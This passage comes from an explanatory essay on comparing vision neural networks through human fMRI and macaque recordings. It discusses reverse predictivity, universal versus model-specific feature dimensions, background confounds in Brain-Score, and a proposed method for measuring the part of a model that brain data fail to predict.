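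The difference between the two directions also matters for choosing models. In the talk *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reported that larger capacity and single-task training improved forward prediction but lowered reverse prediction, while training with several behaviourally meaningful objectives could improve both. A model that scores higher on an ordinary benchmark may therefore have a larger part that the benchmark doesn't cover.

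### Why models look more alike in the brain's space

A brain-based comparison does not keep a random sample of networks' features. Chen and Bonner scored more than 200,000 dimensions of these features on universality and brain similarity. A dimension's universality is how well other networks predict it, measured as the median correlation across those networks. Its brain similarity is how well the fMRI responses of the eight NSD participants predict it, which is reverse prediction with human data. Chen and Bonner used 872 images that all eight participants had viewed, and repeated the analysis for three sets of trained networks.

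| What differed between the networks | Networks | Correlation of the two scores | After allowing for the dimensions' variance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 20 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The last column matters because dimensions with more variance tend to score higher on both measures. Controlling for variance roughly halves the correlations.

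Most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures, meaning they were specific to one network and the brain data didn't predict them. Very few were specific to one network but predictable from the brain. Yet keeping only each network's five or ten most universal dimensions hardly changed its RSA score against visual cortex, and on average raised it slightly.

Comparing models through the brain makes them look more similar than they are, because the features that best distinguish them are the most likely to be missing from the brain data. Suppose two models have 100 features each and share 20 of them. If the brain data capture all 20 shared features but only 2 of the other 80 in each model, the comparison covers 22 features per model. About 91% of those are shared, although the true figure is 20%.

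Chen and Bonner caution against concluding that networks don't differ in meaningful ways. Many dimensions had intermediate values on both scores, so some differences between networks do show up in a comparison through the brain. They also point out that universality depends on which networks are in the set. If researchers trained every network to count red pixels, that feature would be universal among them but have little to do with the brain. A watermark feature could likewise appear in every model being compared and still be absent from the map.

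In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (November 2026), Mineault argues that these findings are compatible with those of Muzellec and Kar, because a small shared core can coexist with many dimensions specific to one model. He suggests that they only seem to conflict because RSA gives little weight to low-variance dimensions. This weighting explains why five dimensions are enough for a good RSA score. Chen and Bonner's scores for individual dimensions don't conflict with reverse prediction, since they also show that the brain data fail to predict most of a network.

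### Whether the missing features matter

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, provide evidence against the view that the missing dimensions are mostly weak and can be ignored. For each of 162 vision models, they calculated how similar the model's late features were for every pair among 22,248 object images. They then summarised each table of similarities with 50 non-negative dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models.

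They also removed each dimension in turn to measure how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarities. The loss was almost uncorrelated with universality (0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions). Dimensions specific to one model therefore contributed about as much to its similarities as universal ones did, but they were worse at predicting macaque IT and people's choices in the odd-one-out task. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of these choices correctly and the other half 37%, with chance at 33%.

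The study covers only the main 50 dimensions of each model, while Chen and Bonner kept every dimension, including very weak ones. Weak dimensions can matter too. In networks whose computations the researchers already knew, *Representation Biases* found that complex, nonlinear computations often appear only in activity with little variance.

Many of the missing features would be hard to describe even if the comparison included them. Mahner and colleagues asked people to look at the top 64 images for each of about a thousand representative dimensions. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Some of the unclear dimensions may be by-products of the decomposition, and others may be real features that people have no words for. A brain-based comparison is easy to interpret partly because it leaves such features out.

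### What the scanner and the photographs miss

Human fMRI can also miss features that the brain does have. If half the neurons in a voxel fired more for a watermark and the other half fired less by the same amount, the voxel's total activity wouldn't change. Slight imbalances within voxels may still show up across many voxels, but only if they are stronger than the noise.

The comparison also loses information about timing. The NSD scanner took one image of the brain every 1.6 seconds, and the analysis reduces each trial to a single response per voxel. Suppose a patch of cortex responds to edges after 0.1 seconds and, following feedback from other areas, to the whole object after 0.3 seconds. Both responses contribute to the same number, so a model that represents only the edges and a model that represents only the object could each predict part of it equally well.

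Noise hides weak features. With 1,000 test images, a feature unrelated to a voxel will typically have a correlation of about 0.03 with it by chance. A feature that truly explains 0.1% of the voxel's variance has a correlation of the same size, so a single voxel isn't enough to tell the two apart. Combining voxels helps and may recover a lot, since Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that methods limited to the most prominent dimensions miss most of the information about images in visual cortex. Some features that look specific to a model may therefore be present in the brain but too weak for the usual analysis to detect.

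The comparison can also miss features that the photographs don't show. NSD's pictures come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. If none of the pictures used for fitting had a watermark, s would be 0 for all of them, and the regression would give it no weight even if people had a brain region devoted to watermarks. Showing people the same photographs more times wouldn't help. Chen and Bonner leave open whether their universal dimensions also apply to other kinds of image, such as drawings.

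### Predictions that depend on the background

Even the part of a model that predicts the brain may not represent what researchers think it does. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested this with macaque IT recordings from the Brain-Score benchmark. The monkeys had viewed objects from eight categories pasted onto random backgrounds. Brain-Score uses the recordings to judge models of object recognition, so the background should have little effect on the scores if they measure what they are meant to.

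The researchers fitted the usual regression and tested it on 168 pairs of images. The model received either the same image as the monkey (the control condition) or the same object from the same viewpoint on a different background (the swap condition). Swapping the background cut the explained variance by more than half for all four networks they tried.

Malhotra and Bowers conclude that much of the prediction comes from features outside the object. They add that the rest could also be misleading, since a network may track an object's texture while the monkey's neurons respond to its shape.

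If the monkey's IT neurons respond to backgrounds, even a perfect model of those neurons would do worse when given a different background, so the swap doesn't show that the control predictions were wrong about IT. A useful control would be to predict one monkey's response from another's while the two view the same object on different backgrounds. If that score also fell by half, the network would be reproducing a real property of IT. If it hardly fell, the network would be relying on backgrounds more than the brain does.

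In either case, a high IT score doesn't measure object recognition alone. A reference space with named regions has the same problem. In the earlier tennis example, one model could predict the EBA from the players and another from the court, and only a picture of an empty court would tell them apart.

### Models for satellite and medical images

These losses matter more when human vision isn't a natural standard for a model's task. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their 162 models mostly suit tasks that people find useful, but the set includes some with narrow training. The 25 networks trained on the Taskonomy tasks had low universality. Their task-group averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all models. Among four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored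 0.102 to 0.106. If other narrow training has the same effect, a brain-based comparison will miss a larger share of a satellite or medical model. The lower brain scores of the DINOv3 networks trained on satellite and cell images fit this expectation.

Suppose two models detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One relies on how the lungs look, and the other on a label printed in the corner of X-rays from the hospital with the sickest patients. If researchers map both models to the brain using everyday photographs, the features that matter for the diagnosis may barely vary across those photographs, and the comparison will mostly concern edges and textures.

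The researchers could show X-rays to people in the scanner instead, but most volunteers can't recognise pneumonia, so their responses may not distinguish healthy lungs from diseased ones. Radiologists would be a better reference, but their responses still wouldn't reflect signs of disease that only a model can detect. Many satellite images include infrared measurements, which people can't see until someone turns them into visible colours, and the choice of colours affects what the brain can respond to.

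For such models, it makes more sense to start by comparing their features and errors directly. Researchers could then use a map to the brain to answer a narrower question, such as whether a radiologist would probably notice what a model relies on.

### Using the remainder

Defenders of brain-based comparison can reply that every method leaves something out. Comparing behaviour alone is also incomplete because, as Feather and colleagues point out, two systems can produce the same outputs from very different internal representations. Muzellec still considers neural networks the strongest mechanistic hypotheses of brain function, and uses reverse prediction to improve them. A partial comparison is useful as long as researchers know roughly what it omits and don't treat two models as equivalent just because they match in the part it covers.

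This is a good defence of using the brain to ask which human-relevant features models share, but it requires researchers to measure the omitted part. They can do so by predicting a model's features X from measured brain responses Y on images not used for fitting, and subtracting the prediction:

R = X − YV

V contains the fitted weights, and X and Y are centred on zero. The remainder R is the part of the model that the brain data don't predict, and its share of the model's variance is ‖R‖²/‖X‖². With noiseless voxels and three independent features of equal variance, this share would be a third for model B and zero for model A. Reporting it next to the forward score would show that the models differ.

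This calculation has to use measured brain responses rather than predicted ones. With 768 features and 10,000 voxels, the features can usually be recovered exactly from the predicted responses, even if some of the weights only reflect noise, so the remainder would be zero for every model. Noise in the measured responses has the opposite effect and makes the remainder too large. Researchers can estimate this effect by repeating the analysis with one, two and three showings of each image and seeing how fast the remainder shrinks.

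Researchers can then test whether the models share this remainder. If model A's features predict model B's remainder, the models have something in common that the brain data don't capture. If A's features don't predict it, the remainder contains a difference between the models. Much of this is possible with existing tools, because Muzellec's *Software & Code* page has public code for comparing models with each other and with monkeys.

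A large remainder may still be irrelevant to what the model does. To test this, researchers could subtract R from the features, run the rest of the network and see which outputs change. Since removing almost anything can do some damage, they should also remove random parts with the same variance for comparison. For model B, removing the remainder would make it start detecting faces in watermarked pictures, which would identify the cause of the error. Researchers could also search a large image collection for pairs that have nearly the same brain coordinates but lead to different outputs. For model B, they would find similar faces with and without watermarks.

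New images can also expose differences in the part of a model that does predict the brain. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues used leading models to create images intended to drive a neuron at 11 firing rates, some far beyond its usual range. They showed the images to monkeys while recording from the neurons. Models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well differed in how precisely their images could control it.
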